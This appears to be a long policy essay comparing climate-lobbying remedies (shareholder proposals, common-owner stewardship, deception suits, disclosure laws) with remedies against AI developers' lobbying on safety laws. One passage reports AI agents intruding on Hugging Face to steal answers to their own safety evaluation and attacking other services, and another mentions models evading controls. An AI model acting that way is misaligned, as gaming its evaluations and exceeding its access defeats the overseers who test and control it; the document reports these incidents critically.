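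They divided each company's spending on climate lobbying by its assets and compared it with that of other companies in the same industry and year. Companies whose carbon intensity was one standard deviation higher spent more on lobbying against climate policy, by 42 per cent of the average. Companies whose patents were one standard deviation greener spent more on lobbying in favour of it, by 108 per cent of the average. Coal companies lobbied against climate policy in 33 per cent of the quarters studied, and oil and gas companies in 27 per cent. Utilities spent the most in favour, followed by carmakers, makers of electronic equipment and drug companies.

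Electricity generators are a useful case because they sell the same product made from different fuels. Leippold and colleagues found that generators that relied more on coal or gas lobbied more against climate policy, though for coal the difference was only 9 per cent of the average. Generators that relied more on nuclear power lobbied more for climate policy, but those with more renewable energy did not, which is odd if companies simply lobby for whatever suits their equipment.

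These results only loosely fit the claim about separable harm. A utility can replace a coal plant and keep its customers, so its harm should be more separable than an oil company's. Yet utilities spent almost as much against climate policy as oil and gas companies did. Perhaps lobbying depends on how much a company would lose on the plants it already owns, even if it could run a profitable business without them.

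The study also can't show that separability causes anything. Carbon-intensive companies may differ from their peers in other ways, such as where they operate or who regulates them. Leippold and colleagues infer companies' positions from political donations, so an oil executive who gives to Republicans because of taxes can make the company's climate lobbying look hostile. They checked for this by having GPT-4 read the descriptions in the lobbying reports. Descriptions with a clear position matched the positions inferred from donations, but more than three quarters had no clear position. Above all, the researchers did not measure whether a shareholder vote, a bad grade or a lawsuit changed anyone's lobbying, so oil companies might lobby hard because remedies fail on them or just because they have more to lose.

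A company's product doesn't reliably predict whether it will leave a trade association either. Unilever left the US Chamber of Commerce, but Microsoft stayed. Total, BP and Shell each quit at least one trade association, while Chevron, which sells much the same thing, kept all of its memberships, so the product can't explain the difference. Their home countries might, since Tallarita cites a study by Dyck and colleagues, who found that European institutional investors affected companies' environmental scores and American ones did not.

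Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all have net-zero goals, but the data centres they need for AI are rapidly increasing their emissions, according to *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026). Cutting emissions used to have little to do with these companies' products, but it may now limit how much computing they can sell. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had neither disclosed their emissions nor made a net-zero pledge.

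We would expect this if companies keep promises only while doing so costs them little money. But investors lost interest at the same time. Funds focused on environmental and social themes took in about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025. Jonas Kron of Trillium Asset Management told Raimonde and Maxwell that about a quarter of Big Tech shareholders had recently voted for better climate disclosure, fewer than in the early 2020s.

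### Owners who hold the whole market

A diversified owner might want a company to give up profit even if the owner doesn't care about strangers. Condon (2021) makes this case for climate in *Externalities and the Common Owner*.

1. Index funds, pension funds and other large investors own a slice of nearly every listed company.
2. When one of those companies imposes costs on the others, the investor gains on the first and loses on the rest.
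3. If the investor's share of the losses prevented is greater than its share of the profit given up, it is better off when the company stops.
4. Large investors can make companies listen, by voting on directors, influencing managers' pay, meeting them privately and backing shareholder proposals.
5. They therefore have a financial reason to make a company act against its own profit.

Condon gives an example in which the asset manager BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 per cent and each company's share price falls by 20 per cent. BlackRock loses $6.3 billion on the two holdings. Under a standard model of climate and the economy, however, the rest of its portfolio avoids $9.7 billion in damage, for a net gain of $3.4 billion. Condon calls this an oversimplification.

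The argument would also explain why investors ask about lobbying. In 2018 a coalition of 74 investors filed proposals on lobbying disclosure at 14 emissions-intensive companies. Investors making such requests said that lobbying against a company's public positions could harm its reputation. Condon finds this puzzling, because if the lobbying was secret, disclosure would cause the embarrassment it was supposed to prevent. This objection is slightly overstated, since secret lobbying can become public anyway, but protecting the rest of the portfolio does seem a more natural motive.

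Tallarita disputes almost every step. Investors have little influence over companies with powerful insiders, and such companies are common. Tallarita examined 253 coal, oil and gas companies in a broad global index. Insiders owned more than 20 per cent of the shares in 94 per cent of those outside the United States, Canada and Britain.

The investors also bear only part of the damage. A fund loses money when climate change hurts large listed companies, but not when it hurts households or small farms. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 per cent of the world's people but provide only 8 per cent of the revenue of the companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds.

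How much an investor would pay to prevent distant harm also depends on the discount rate. Tallarita imagines a fund that owns 1 per cent of the economy and could prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2100. If it discounted the future at 2 to 3 per cent a year, as most experts recommend for climate policy, it would pay between $1 billion and $2 billion in 2023. At 7 per cent, roughly the historical return on shares, it would pay only $55 million.

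Condon also discounted at 7 per cent and still found a benefit, because the model counted damage throughout the century. Discounting matters less when the harm arrives sooner. At 7 per cent, a dollar lost in 2100 was worth about half a cent in 2023, while a dollar lost in ten years is worth about 50 cents. Discounting is therefore a much weaker reason to ignore AI risk, at least for investors who expect the danger soon.

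Tallarita's last objection is that asset managers run many funds whose interests conflict. In one simulation, a cut in emissions takes $1 trillion off the value of oil companies and adds $1.2 trillion to everything else. State Street's main S&P 500 fund gains $2.6 billion, but its energy fund, a sixteenth of the size, loses $4.2 billion. A manager can't legally sacrifice one fund's investors for another's. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, also doubts that such stewardship would leave diversified investors better off overall.

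The law doesn't help diversified owners much either. *Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2021) describes *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2022 complaint in which the plaintiff accused Meta's directors of ignoring the costs Meta imposed on its shareholders' other investments. A Delaware court dismissed it in 2024, holding that directors owe duties to shareholders only as investors in that company. Shareholders may vote with their whole portfolio in mind, but they can't make the board consider it.

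These investors' record is not very encouraging. Leippold and colleagues looked at the 1 per cent of institutions that held the largest number of stocks. When a company disclosed one standard deviation more anti-climate lobbying, these institutions' combined stake in it fell by 0.9 percentage points. Selling may protect a fund from a risky stock, but it does not change the lobbying. Hart and Zingales add that if divestment has any effect on prices, it moves the shares to people who care less.

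### Would the same owners restrain an AI developer?

A catastrophe that killed millions of people or shut down the financial system would be terrible for any broad portfolio, so the first steps of Condon's argument fit AI well. The argument fits less well when an investor compares the losses prevented with the profit given up, because AI companies make up a much larger part of the market than oil companies do.

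In Tallarita's simulation, oil companies account for about 5 per cent of total market value. Dharmapala and Khanna note that by mid-2021, before the AI boom, six large technology companies made up around 25 per cent of the S&P 500. Not all of that value depends on AI, but chipmakers, data-centre builders and power companies now also depend on AI.

An illustrative calculation shows why this matters. Let a be the fraction of a portfolio invested in companies that depend on AI, c the fraction of their value that a safety law would destroy, and D the fraction of the whole portfolio that a catastrophe would destroy. If the law reduces the probability of catastrophe by r, it benefits the portfolio when

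r × D > a × c, or r > (a × c) / D

The figures below are invented, except that the 5 per cent comes from oil's share in Tallarita's simulation.

| Case | a | c | D | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as small a part of the market as oil | 5% | 10% | 50% | 1 percentage point |
| AI a large part of the market | 30% | 10% | 50% | 6 points |
| The same, but catastrophe destroys everything | 30% | 10% | 100% | 3 points |
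| The same as the second case, but with a cheap law | 30% | 1% | 50% | 0.6 points |

To support a law, an investor with 30 per cent of its money in AI needs to believe the law is six times as effective as it would have to be if AI were the size of the oil industry. Few investors will believe that a single law cuts the chance of catastrophe by six percentage points. Many could believe in a cut of 0.6 points, so diversified owners might well support laws that cost developers little.

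The calculation leaves out a lot. AI may raise profits at companies that only use it, which would make a restrictive law more expensive, or it may put some of them out of business, which would make the law less expensive. An asset manager with a technology fund would face the same conflict as State Street with its energy fund.

A portfolio also cannot lose more than its full value, so in the third case human extinction counts as no worse than a stock market that falls to zero while everyone survives. The members of a pension fund would think extinction was worse. A fund manager who considers only the portfolio will therefore accept more risk of extinction than the members would, which makes Hart and Zingales' suggestion that managers ask investors what they want look especially sensible here.

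### A frontier developer without founder control

Anthropic's founders can defeat any shareholder proposal, so a failed vote there would be weak evidence about whether the core product was the problem. The effect of the core product would be easier to isolate at a hypothetical frontier developer with no controlling holder, no trust and one vote per share. In this hypothetical, the funds that own Chevron also own the developer, and the SEC still requires companies to print shareholders' proposals.

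A proposal asking for a report on the company's lobbying could plausibly win a majority, as the Chevron proposal did. The report would cost almost nothing and would not delay any models. Growth investors might support the proposal to learn what the company was doing with their money, and index funds might support it to learn about risks to their other holdings.

Now suppose a second proposal asks the company to stop opposing a law that would reduce its value by 10 per cent. An investor who owned only this company would bear that full loss. A diversified owner would do better only if the law reduced the risk by several points, as in the second case in the table. Most shareholders would probably vote against the proposal, though those who cared about the public might vote for it anyway. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), Hart and Zingales point out that shareholders sometimes push companies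 to take actions that may reduce market value.

At the real Anthropic, both proposals would fail if the founders opposed them. The tie to the core product is a good explanation for why shareholders would not demand strict regulation, but the founders' votes, rather than that tie, explain why shareholders could not get a lobbying report.

Microsoft and Amazon come closest to the imaginary company. They also sell many things besides AI, so a strict safety law would cost their shareholders a smaller fraction of the company's value. If a proposal against lobbying on AI safety can't do well at these two companies, it probably wouldn't do better at one that sold only AI.

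Dispersed ownership could also make a safety-minded developer worse. Hart and Zingales describe an "amoral drift" in public companies, in which a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy a clean company and run it dirty. Shareholders who would have voted against the change sell anyway, because no single sale decides the outcome and each wants the higher price. Hart and Zingales think this danger has shrunk, since modern takeover defences effectively force a bidder to win a vote. But fund managers who believe they must maximise returns could still vote for the dirty option.

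Founders could in principle behave like diversified owners. Dharmapala and Khanna define "controller wealth concentration" as the fraction of a controlling shareholder's wealth held in the controlled company's stock. Extra votes per share let a founder lower that fraction without losing control, by selling most of the stock and investing the proceeds across the rest of the market. A founder who did this would have both a financial reason to avoid harming other companies and the power to act on it.

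In practice founders rarely diversify. In a sample of 25 large technology-focused companies, Dharmapala and Khanna found that founders held from about 50 per cent to nearly 100 per cent of their wealth in their own company, with the figure over 90 per cent at Facebook. The Anthropic founders' pledged gifts won't change this by themselves, because someone who owns only Anthropic stock and gives most of it away still has all their remaining wealth in Anthropic.

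Index funds seem to have noticed that controlling holders are an obstacle. According to an earlier version of *Controlling Externalities*, the funds concentrate their environmental engagements in countries where companies have dispersed owners.

### Safety work that costs only part of the revenue

Much of what AI safety laws require would leave most of a developer's business intact. A company can still sell a model if it has to test it for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These requirements are more like a ban on flaring gas than a phase-out of oil. If Senator Wiener was right that SB 1047 only held large labs to their promises, the extra cost of complying should have been small.

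Delay need not be ruinous either. Suppose a model sells for a year before a better one replaces it. A month's delay for testing would cost at most a twelfth of its revenue, and probably less because customers would keep paying for the previous model. A developer that waited alone might lose customers to a faster rival, but a law that made every developer wait would prevent much of that loss.

This reply defeats the claim that AI risk is simply inseparable from the product, but a safety test is cheap only if the model passes. If the model fails and the law forbids its release, the developer loses the model's revenue until it can fix the problem. If testing costs 1 per cent of a model's expected revenue, and one model in twenty fails and never goes on sale, the expected cost of the law is about 6 per cent of revenue. If half of all models failed, it would be about 51 per cent. The harm therefore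 becomes harder to separate from the product as models become more dangerous.

A developer confident in its models should therefore have little objection to a testing law. If it fights one hard, it may expect some models to fail, or it may distrust the testers, fear lawsuits or worry that a stricter law will follow. A lobbying report that gave the developer's reasons for opposing each bill would help shareholders tell these explanations apart.

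Campaigners would have the best chance with investors if they concentrated on companies' lobbying against laws on testing, security and incident reporting, and left arguments about halting development to legislators. The low cost of such laws to developers would not guarantee success, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047.

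## Harm that has not happened yet, and lawsuits over deception

A safety-testing law costs a developer money as soon as it takes effect, but the disaster it aims to prevent may be years away or may never happen. An investor can account for that uncertainty by multiplying the loss by its probability, while a judge generally looks for someone who has already been harmed.

Lawsuits over harm that is predicted but has not yet occurred on the scale feared face three obstacles. First, nobody has suffered the injury yet, so nobody can claim compensation for it, and US federal courts require plaintiffs to show an actual or imminent injury. Second, nobody can measure the damage, because there are no losses to add up yet. Third, people disagree about whether the harm will happen at all, so a developer that plays it down may be honest, whether or not it is right.

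State attorneys general can often sue without showing that anyone was injured or calculating damages, because consumer protection laws let them seek penalties and court orders for deceptive conduct alone. Disagreement about the future is a harder problem, because any plaintiff still has to prove that the company misled someone, and a sincere forecast usually doesn't count as misleading, even if it proves badly wrong.

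### Climate harm used to be a forecast too

An Exxon scientist warned the company's managers about global warming in 1977, when very little warming was visible. Governments agreed on the Paris goal in 2015, American cities and counties began their main wave of lawsuits against oil companies in 2017, and Chevron's shareholders voted on its climate lobbying in 2020. Campaigners built most of their remedies about forty years after the industry first studied the problem.

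The argument against transfer compares a late stage of the climate case with an early stage of the AI case. AI policy looks rather advanced compared with climate policy in 1980. Developers already publish warnings, a state has sued one of them over its safety claims, and California penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk.

Climate change gets worse gradually, which gives plaintiffs one advantage. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, in April 2018. In December 2021 the Marshall Fire destroyed about 1,000 structures in the county, making it the costliest fire in Colorado's history, as Drugmand (2026) notes in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*. A court can measure local losses like these, though scientists would have to work out how much climate change contributed to them. An AI catastrophe might arrive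 without a long run of smaller losses before it. If it were bad enough, no plaintiffs or courts would remain, so a remedy that only compensates victims would be useless.

### Harm that AI has already done

Some plaintiffs are already suing over harm from AI. A woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment. Florida's attorney general, who is also suing OpenAI, points to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT (ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*).

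These cases don't depend on a forecast, but the harms in them are very different from the catastrophes that safety laws address. Each case concerns a small number of victims and a chatbot's conversations with one user. SB 53 covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could make ChatGPT much safer for teenagers without making a future model any less able to help build a weapon.

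The Hugging Face hack is closer to what researchers fear. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that its agent had intruded for several days, taking more than 17,000 actions, to steal the answers to its own safety evaluation. According to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), other OpenAI agents attacked the coding service RubyGems and gained access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they weaken the claim that loss of control is pure speculation, and they gave officials something to investigate. A coalition of state attorneys general said that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

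### What a deception suit must prove

Plaintiffs can sue a company for deception under several kinds of law, some of which require much more evidence of harm than others. A statement is "material" if it would matter to a reasonable person deciding whether to buy the product or the shares.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Must harm already have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection, brought by a state | The company made a material statement, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Usually not, for a penalty or court order |
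| Fraudulent misrepresentation | The company knowingly said something false, and someone relied on it and lost by it | Yes, though not the catastrophe |
| Federal securities fraud | The company made a materially misleading statement knowingly or recklessly, and investors relied on it and lost money when the truth came out | Investors must have lost money |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with a right the whole public shares, such as safety | Not always, for an order to stop; yes, for compensation |

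A public nuisance claim doesn't strictly require deception, but cities suing over tobacco, opioids and oil have combined the two by arguing that companies used misleading marketing to sell more of a harmful product. Boulder takes this approach. A nuisance claim also lets a court consider damage to people who never bought anything from the company, a group that would include most victims of an AI catastrophe.

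### New York's failed case against ExxonMobil

In 2018 New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil under the Martin Act, a state securities law. The act strongly favours the government because it doesn't require proof that a company meant to deceive or that investors relied on what it said.

The case concerned two figures that ExxonMobil used for the future cost of carbon emissions. The company told investors that it allowed for future climate rules by using a "proxy cost" for carbon, which rose to as much as $80 a ton by 2040 in developed countries. It used that figure to estimate global demand for oil and gas, but often used a lower one to estimate what emissions from its own projects might cost. The state said that investors would have thought the higher figure applied to both, which made the projects look safer than they were.

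Justice Barry Ostrager heard the case without a jury and rejected it in December 2019. He accepted that the two figures measured different things, and found no material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. The state had called no investor who claimed to have been misled. At the end of the trial, it had also dropped its remaining fraud claims, which required more proof. Ostrager added that he was not excusing ExxonMobil's contribution to climate change, because this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case".

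New York lost on what a particular statement meant and how much it mattered to investors, not on whether climate harm had happened yet. A lawsuit over a sentence in an AI developer's safety framework, the document that explains how it tests and limits dangerous models, would face the same problem. Many of these sentences are technical, and a judge might accept the company's reading of them even if the company was lobbying against safety bills.

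### Boulder's case at the Supreme Court

Boulder's suit has lasted longer than New York's but has not reached trial. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026), the suit's claims include nuisance, trespass, conspiracy and unjust enrichment, and rest on both fossil fuel production and advertising that allegedly misled the public about climate change. The Colorado Supreme Court let the case continue in May 2025. The companies then took it to the US Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 5 October 2026 and had not ruled at last report.

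The companies argue that federal law bars states from awarding damages over global emissions. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that "this case is not about emissions. It's about deception", as Drugmand reports. But the justices treated it as a pollution case for much of the argument. Brett Kavanaugh suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" limiting what states could do about pollution from elsewhere. Elena Kagan noted that the case resembled suits against tobacco and opioid makers, but said Boulder's theory seemed to depend on the companies being responsible for excessive emissions.

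Several justices also doubted whether they could hear the case, since the Colorado courts had not finished with it. If the Court dismisses it for that reason, or splits four to four (possible because Samuel Alito has recused himself), Boulder can continue its lawsuit in Colorado. A clear win for the companies could end more than two dozen similar cases, according to Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*.

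Such a win might do much less damage to suits against AI developers. The companies seeking it rely partly on the Clean Air Act, and Congress has passed no comparable law on AI. They also argue more broadly that the Constitution itself stops states from applying their own law to conduct beyond their borders. That argument could threaten AI suits too, but Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at UCLA, said it "had a bad day". Congress is the larger threat to AI suits because it could pass a law blocking them. OpenAI, Google and Meta have backed a federal moratorium on state AI laws. If Congress passed one broad enough to cover lawsuits, successful lobbying would protect the developers from this remedy.

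Lawsuits over deception have a poor record even on climate. One of the best-known has been tied up for eight years in a dispute over whether it may proceed. When Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked the oil companies' lawyer about their injury, he conceded that it consisted only of legal fees so far. Oil companies can afford those fees, which alone are unlikely to make them support a carbon price.

### What AI developers might have lied about

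Plaintiffs accuse oil companies of knowing about a danger and denying it. In the Boulder case, experts filed a history of what ExxonMobil and Suncor knew and concealed (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Experts File Friend-of-the-Court Brief in Suncor v Boulder* (2026)). AI developers, by contrast, seem to have warned of the danger publicly. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he signed the statement that compared the risk to nuclear war. A plaintiff would therefore struggle to show that OpenAI hid the risk of extinction.

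Florida is nevertheless trying to use such warnings against OpenAI. In June 2026 it sued the company and Altman under its consumer protection law and for negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) contrasts what OpenAI told customers, including parents, about the safety of ChatGPT with what its leaders said about AI elsewhere. Florida quotes the 2015 remark as evidence that Altman knew of the danger. His knowledge could affect how much OpenAI pays, because Florida law allows civil penalties only for wilful violations, in which the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

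OpenAI has a good reply to part of this. Altman's gravest warnings were about future systems, while the company's advertising is about a current product, so both could be true. For the contradiction to support its case, Florida has to show that ChatGPT itself was unsafe in ways OpenAI hid in its marketing. The deaths Florida cites are better evidence of that than Altman's warnings.

Promises about safety are a more direct target. According to Florida, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on how to control advanced AI, but gave it only 1 to 2 per cent, much of that on its oldest hardware. If so, OpenAI broke an important promise, but a broken promise is generally fraudulent only if the company never intended to keep it. The wording also matters, as it did in New York. OpenAI's 2023 announcement offered 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then,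 to be used over four years, which is less than 20 per cent of everything it later acquired. Florida would also have to show that consumers cared about the pledge, and few people subscribe to ChatGPT because of how OpenAI divides its computing power among researchers.

Statements about testing are probably the best target for a deception lawsuit, because a company either ran a test or didn't. Florida alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o, released in 2024, one week of evaluation when it needed months, so that it could launch a day before Google. The company's preparedness team reportedly admitted that the process was "squeezed". If OpenAI had told buyers that it completed a particular set of tests, a court could check that claim against its records without deciding whether AI will ever cause a catastrophe. But much of Florida's evidence comes from news articles, so the state will need documents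 and witnesses.

Campaigners against lobbying would most like to sue over companies' claims to support regulation, but these claims make the weakest case. "We support regulation" is too vague to be false, since nearly every company supports some law. Lehane's claim that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 is more specific and is misleading about the past, but he was addressing the policy debate rather than customers.

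Plaintiffs have sometimes turned a company's public relations into a false advertising case. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued Nike in 1998 over letters and press statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court held in 2002 that these could count as commercial speech, which has less protection than political speech, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. But Nike was describing its own supply chain, and an AI developer's views on a bill are much closer to political speech. California voters have also since limited private suits of this kind to people who lost money or property, and a misleading statement about SB 53 would cause few people such a loss.

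In September 2026, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. The state called OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" (Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026)) and said the company had "publicly endorsed" the request by calling for outside restraints on AI. Attorney General James Uthmeier said Altman could join the motion if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

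This is a clever way to hold a company to its stated policy, but OpenAI can fairly object that it asked for rules that would also bind its competitors, not for an order against it alone. If courts accept public warnings as evidence against the companies that make them, company lawyers will advise executives to stop giving warnings. Even if campaigners win a case, they might then no longer have such statements to use when criticising the companies' lobbying.

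### Courts protect lobbying itself

A developer can usually lobby against a safety bill without being liable for the consequences, even if its motives are selfish. Lawyers call this the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court decisions that applied it to antitrust law. The first, in 1961, involved railroads that had campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers. Their publicity firm had spread their arguments through groups that appeared independent. The Court held that the campaign did not break antitrust law, even though it was deceptive. The second decision, in 1965, protected a mineworkers' union and large coal companies that had lobbied officials together.

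Many courts have extended the Noerr-Pennington doctrine beyond antitrust claims because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. A state therefore couldn't get damages from Google, Meta or OpenAI for opposing SB 1047, even if the bill would have prevented a later disaster. An order forbidding a company to lobby would be even harder to get.

The protection doesn't cover a sham, in which a company uses a government process only to burden a competitor, without caring about the result. In the US government's case against the tobacco industry, a federal appeals court held that the protection doesn't cover deliberate fraud either. But courts have tolerated falsehoods more in politics than in courtrooms, and a prediction that a bill would drive startups out of California is an opinion rather than a lie.

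The doctrine also does not cover bribery. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, paid about $60 million to groups controlled by the speaker of the state's House of Representatives, who helped pass a law rescuing two nuclear plants. Shareholders sued on the company's behalf and settled in 2022 for $180 million. Under the settlement, six directors would leave and the board would supervise lobbying more closely. The shareholders achieved more than Chevron's did with a majority vote, but only because the lobbying involved a crime.

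A plaintiff can still use lobbying as evidence. In the 1965 case, the Supreme Court said that a trial judge could admit evidence of protected lobbying if it helped to show the purpose of other conduct. If a developer privately told a legislator that its tests could not detect a dangerous ability, but told customers that the tests could, the statement to the legislator might help to prove that the statement to customers was false. If the plaintiff won, the company would have to pay for misleading its customers but could continue lobbying as before.

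### Penalties for false statements about AI safety

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, removes some of these difficulties. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead the public about whether they follow it. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed or that a customer relied on the statement. The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

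In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which reached the high-risk level, without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous".

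That defence is awkward but may be sufficient. A developer writes its own framework, so vague drafting can help it argue later that it read the document reasonably and in good faith. The Midas Project also can't sue, because only California's attorney general can enforce the law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Florida valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so one penalty would be less than $1.18 for every million dollars of the company's value. Florida's older consumer law could cost OpenAI far more. Its maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026), and Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted each of a million users as a separate violation, which it might well refuse to do, the limit would be $10 billion.

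New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It lets the state's attorney general sue large developers that fail to make required reports or make false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws give campaigners an advantage they lacked on climate, where they had to fit their complaints into statutes about advertising and shares. But the laws don't ensure that a company's lobbying matches what it says. A developer could describe its risks accurately, follow its framework exactly, and still spend millions to defeat the next bill.

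### What a stock market listing adds

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that such warnings used to carry little risk for the company and even helped its brand, but that in a prospectus they carry legal liability. This is only partly right, because securities law punishes a company for leaving out or understating a risk, but rarely for overstating one. The warning therefore mostly protects the company, since an investor who later loses money can't easily claim that it hid the danger.

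A risk warning protects a company less well if it describes as a possibility something that has already happened. Facebook told investors that people might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue over this. A developer would face the same objection if it wrote that its models "could" evade controls after they had already done so in ways that mattered to investors. Florida's motion cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan), so investors' lawyers have good reason to compare the prospectus with the incident records.

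Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 also lets buyers in a public offering recover money if the registration statement was materially misleading, without proving that the company intended to mislead them. Private investors generally lack this right. In an initial public offering, the company can't use the usual legal protection for forecasts, because Congress excluded these offerings from it.

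Section 11 measures an investor's loss from the price they paid, or the offer price if that is lower. Suppose someone bought Anthropic shares at $111 on the first morning and sued when they were worth $60. The offer price was $83, so the most they could recover would be

$83 − $60 = $23 a share

and not the $51 they had actually lost. Anthropic could reduce this further by showing that something else caused the fall.

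Investors can also sue over reports and public statements made after the listing, but for those they must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Fraud law already covered private share sales, but a public market makes class actions much easier. Courts presume that the market price reflects important public statements, so investors don't each have to prove that they read them. SpaceX's ban on class actions would remove much of this benefit if courts uphold it.

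To use these rights against a developer that claimed to support safety laws while lobbying against them, investors would need to show that the truth lowered the share price. This may be possible, since Leippold and colleagues found that share prices fell when companies disclosed lobbying against climate policy. But investors in AI may welcome the news that a company is fighting a costly law, and if the price rises, nobody has a loss to sue over. A company is also usually not liable for staying silent about its lobbying, unless the silence makes something else it said misleading.

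Finally, the deadline to sue may pass before the harm appears. Section 11 claims expire three years after the offering at the latest, so Anthropic's first public investors have until about November 2029. If the prospectus understates a danger that becomes visible only in 2030, those investors will be too late to sue over it under Section 11.

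## Disclosing and scoring lobbying without an agreed target

Lobbying reports come out every three months, whereas a deception suit can take years. An outside group can also grade a company's lobbying without permission from a court, a regulator or a founder. Founder control therefore weakens disclosure and scoring less than it weakens a shareholder vote.

Climate campaigners usually combined disclosure with scoring. Once they knew what a company had lobbied for, they could compare it with the Paris Agreement. AI has no comparable policy benchmark, so disclosure and scoring must be separate remedies. A developer can disclose that it opposed a bill even if there is no agreement on whether the bill was good, but a scorer has to decide whether it was good before marking the developer down for opposing it.

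### What the public record shows

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act applies to any company that spends more than a small amount on federal lobbying, whether or not its shares trade publicly, so OpenAI files the same forms as Alphabet. Each quarter a developer reports roughly how much it spent, who its lobbyists were, which bills or topics they discussed, and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or particular agencies.

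Public Citizen worked out from these forms that 63 of Microsoft's lobbyists, 55 of Meta's and 45 of Google's worked on AI at some point in 2025. The forms don't show what any of them asked for. A developer doesn't have to attach text it proposed or name the legislators its lobbyists met. It also doesn't divide its spending by issue, so Leippold and colleagues had to spread each report's total evenly across the issues listed in it. A $600,000 report with six issues, one of them climate, would count as $100,000 of climate lobbying however the company had divided its effort.

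Informal contact often doesn't appear on disclosure forms. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a company generally doesn't count as a lobbyist. Dario Amodei said in December that he would personally join Anthropic's state and federal lobbying, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), but a few meetings with senators probably wouldn't get him listed as a lobbyist. The Act also exempts written answers to a legislator's request for specific information. Some reported lobbying is hard to identify because it is described so generally. Public Citizen points out that a company reporting work on "energy infrastructure" may have been lobbying about data centres.

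In California, companies that employ lobbyists report each quarter what they paid and which bills and agency decisions they tried to influence, again without saying which side they took. But the legislature's committees publish bill analyses that usually list the organisations for and against. These lists help explain why outsiders know more about developers' positions on SB 1047 and SB 53 than about what the same companies ask for in Congress.

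Companies join the EU's Transparency Register because senior officials at the European Commission won't normally meet unregistered lobbyists. A developer's entry lists the EU laws it is trying to influence, the associations it belongs to, the number of people involved in its lobbying and a range for its annual lobbying costs. Commissioners and senior officials also publish lists of their meetings. Companies don't have to state their positions in the register, but anyone can request documents from the Commission. In 2023 *Time* used documents obtained this way to report that OpenAI had privately argued against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk" under the AI Act, while Sam Altman was calling for regulation in public.

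American freedom of information law doesn't cover Congress. If a developer gives a congressional office a draft bill, the public will normally see it only if the developer publishes it or somebody leaks it.

### Companies that disclose nothing

Few companies disclose more about their lobbying than the law requires. Danu Insight, a climate technology non-profit, used AI to search about 250,000 annual reports, web pages and other documents from more than 8,500 listed companies. Trellis' *'Profound' secrecy in corporate climate lobbying exposed in AI-powered study* (2025) reports that 78 per cent disclosed nothing about their climate lobbying, and 75 per cent showed no sign of a process for overseeing it. Only 6 per cent got top marks for transparency, which meant saying what policies they had lobbied on, how, and with what aim. Fewer than 1 per cent got top marks for oversight.

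Some of these companies may not lobby on climate, in which case they have nothing to disclose and the 78 per cent overstates the problem. Companies in sectors more exposed to climate policy, including energy, disclosed more. Danu suggests that pressure from regulators and critics makes companies more open. If so, AI developers may disclose more as their lobbying attracts attention, though the study can't show that pressure caused the greater disclosure.

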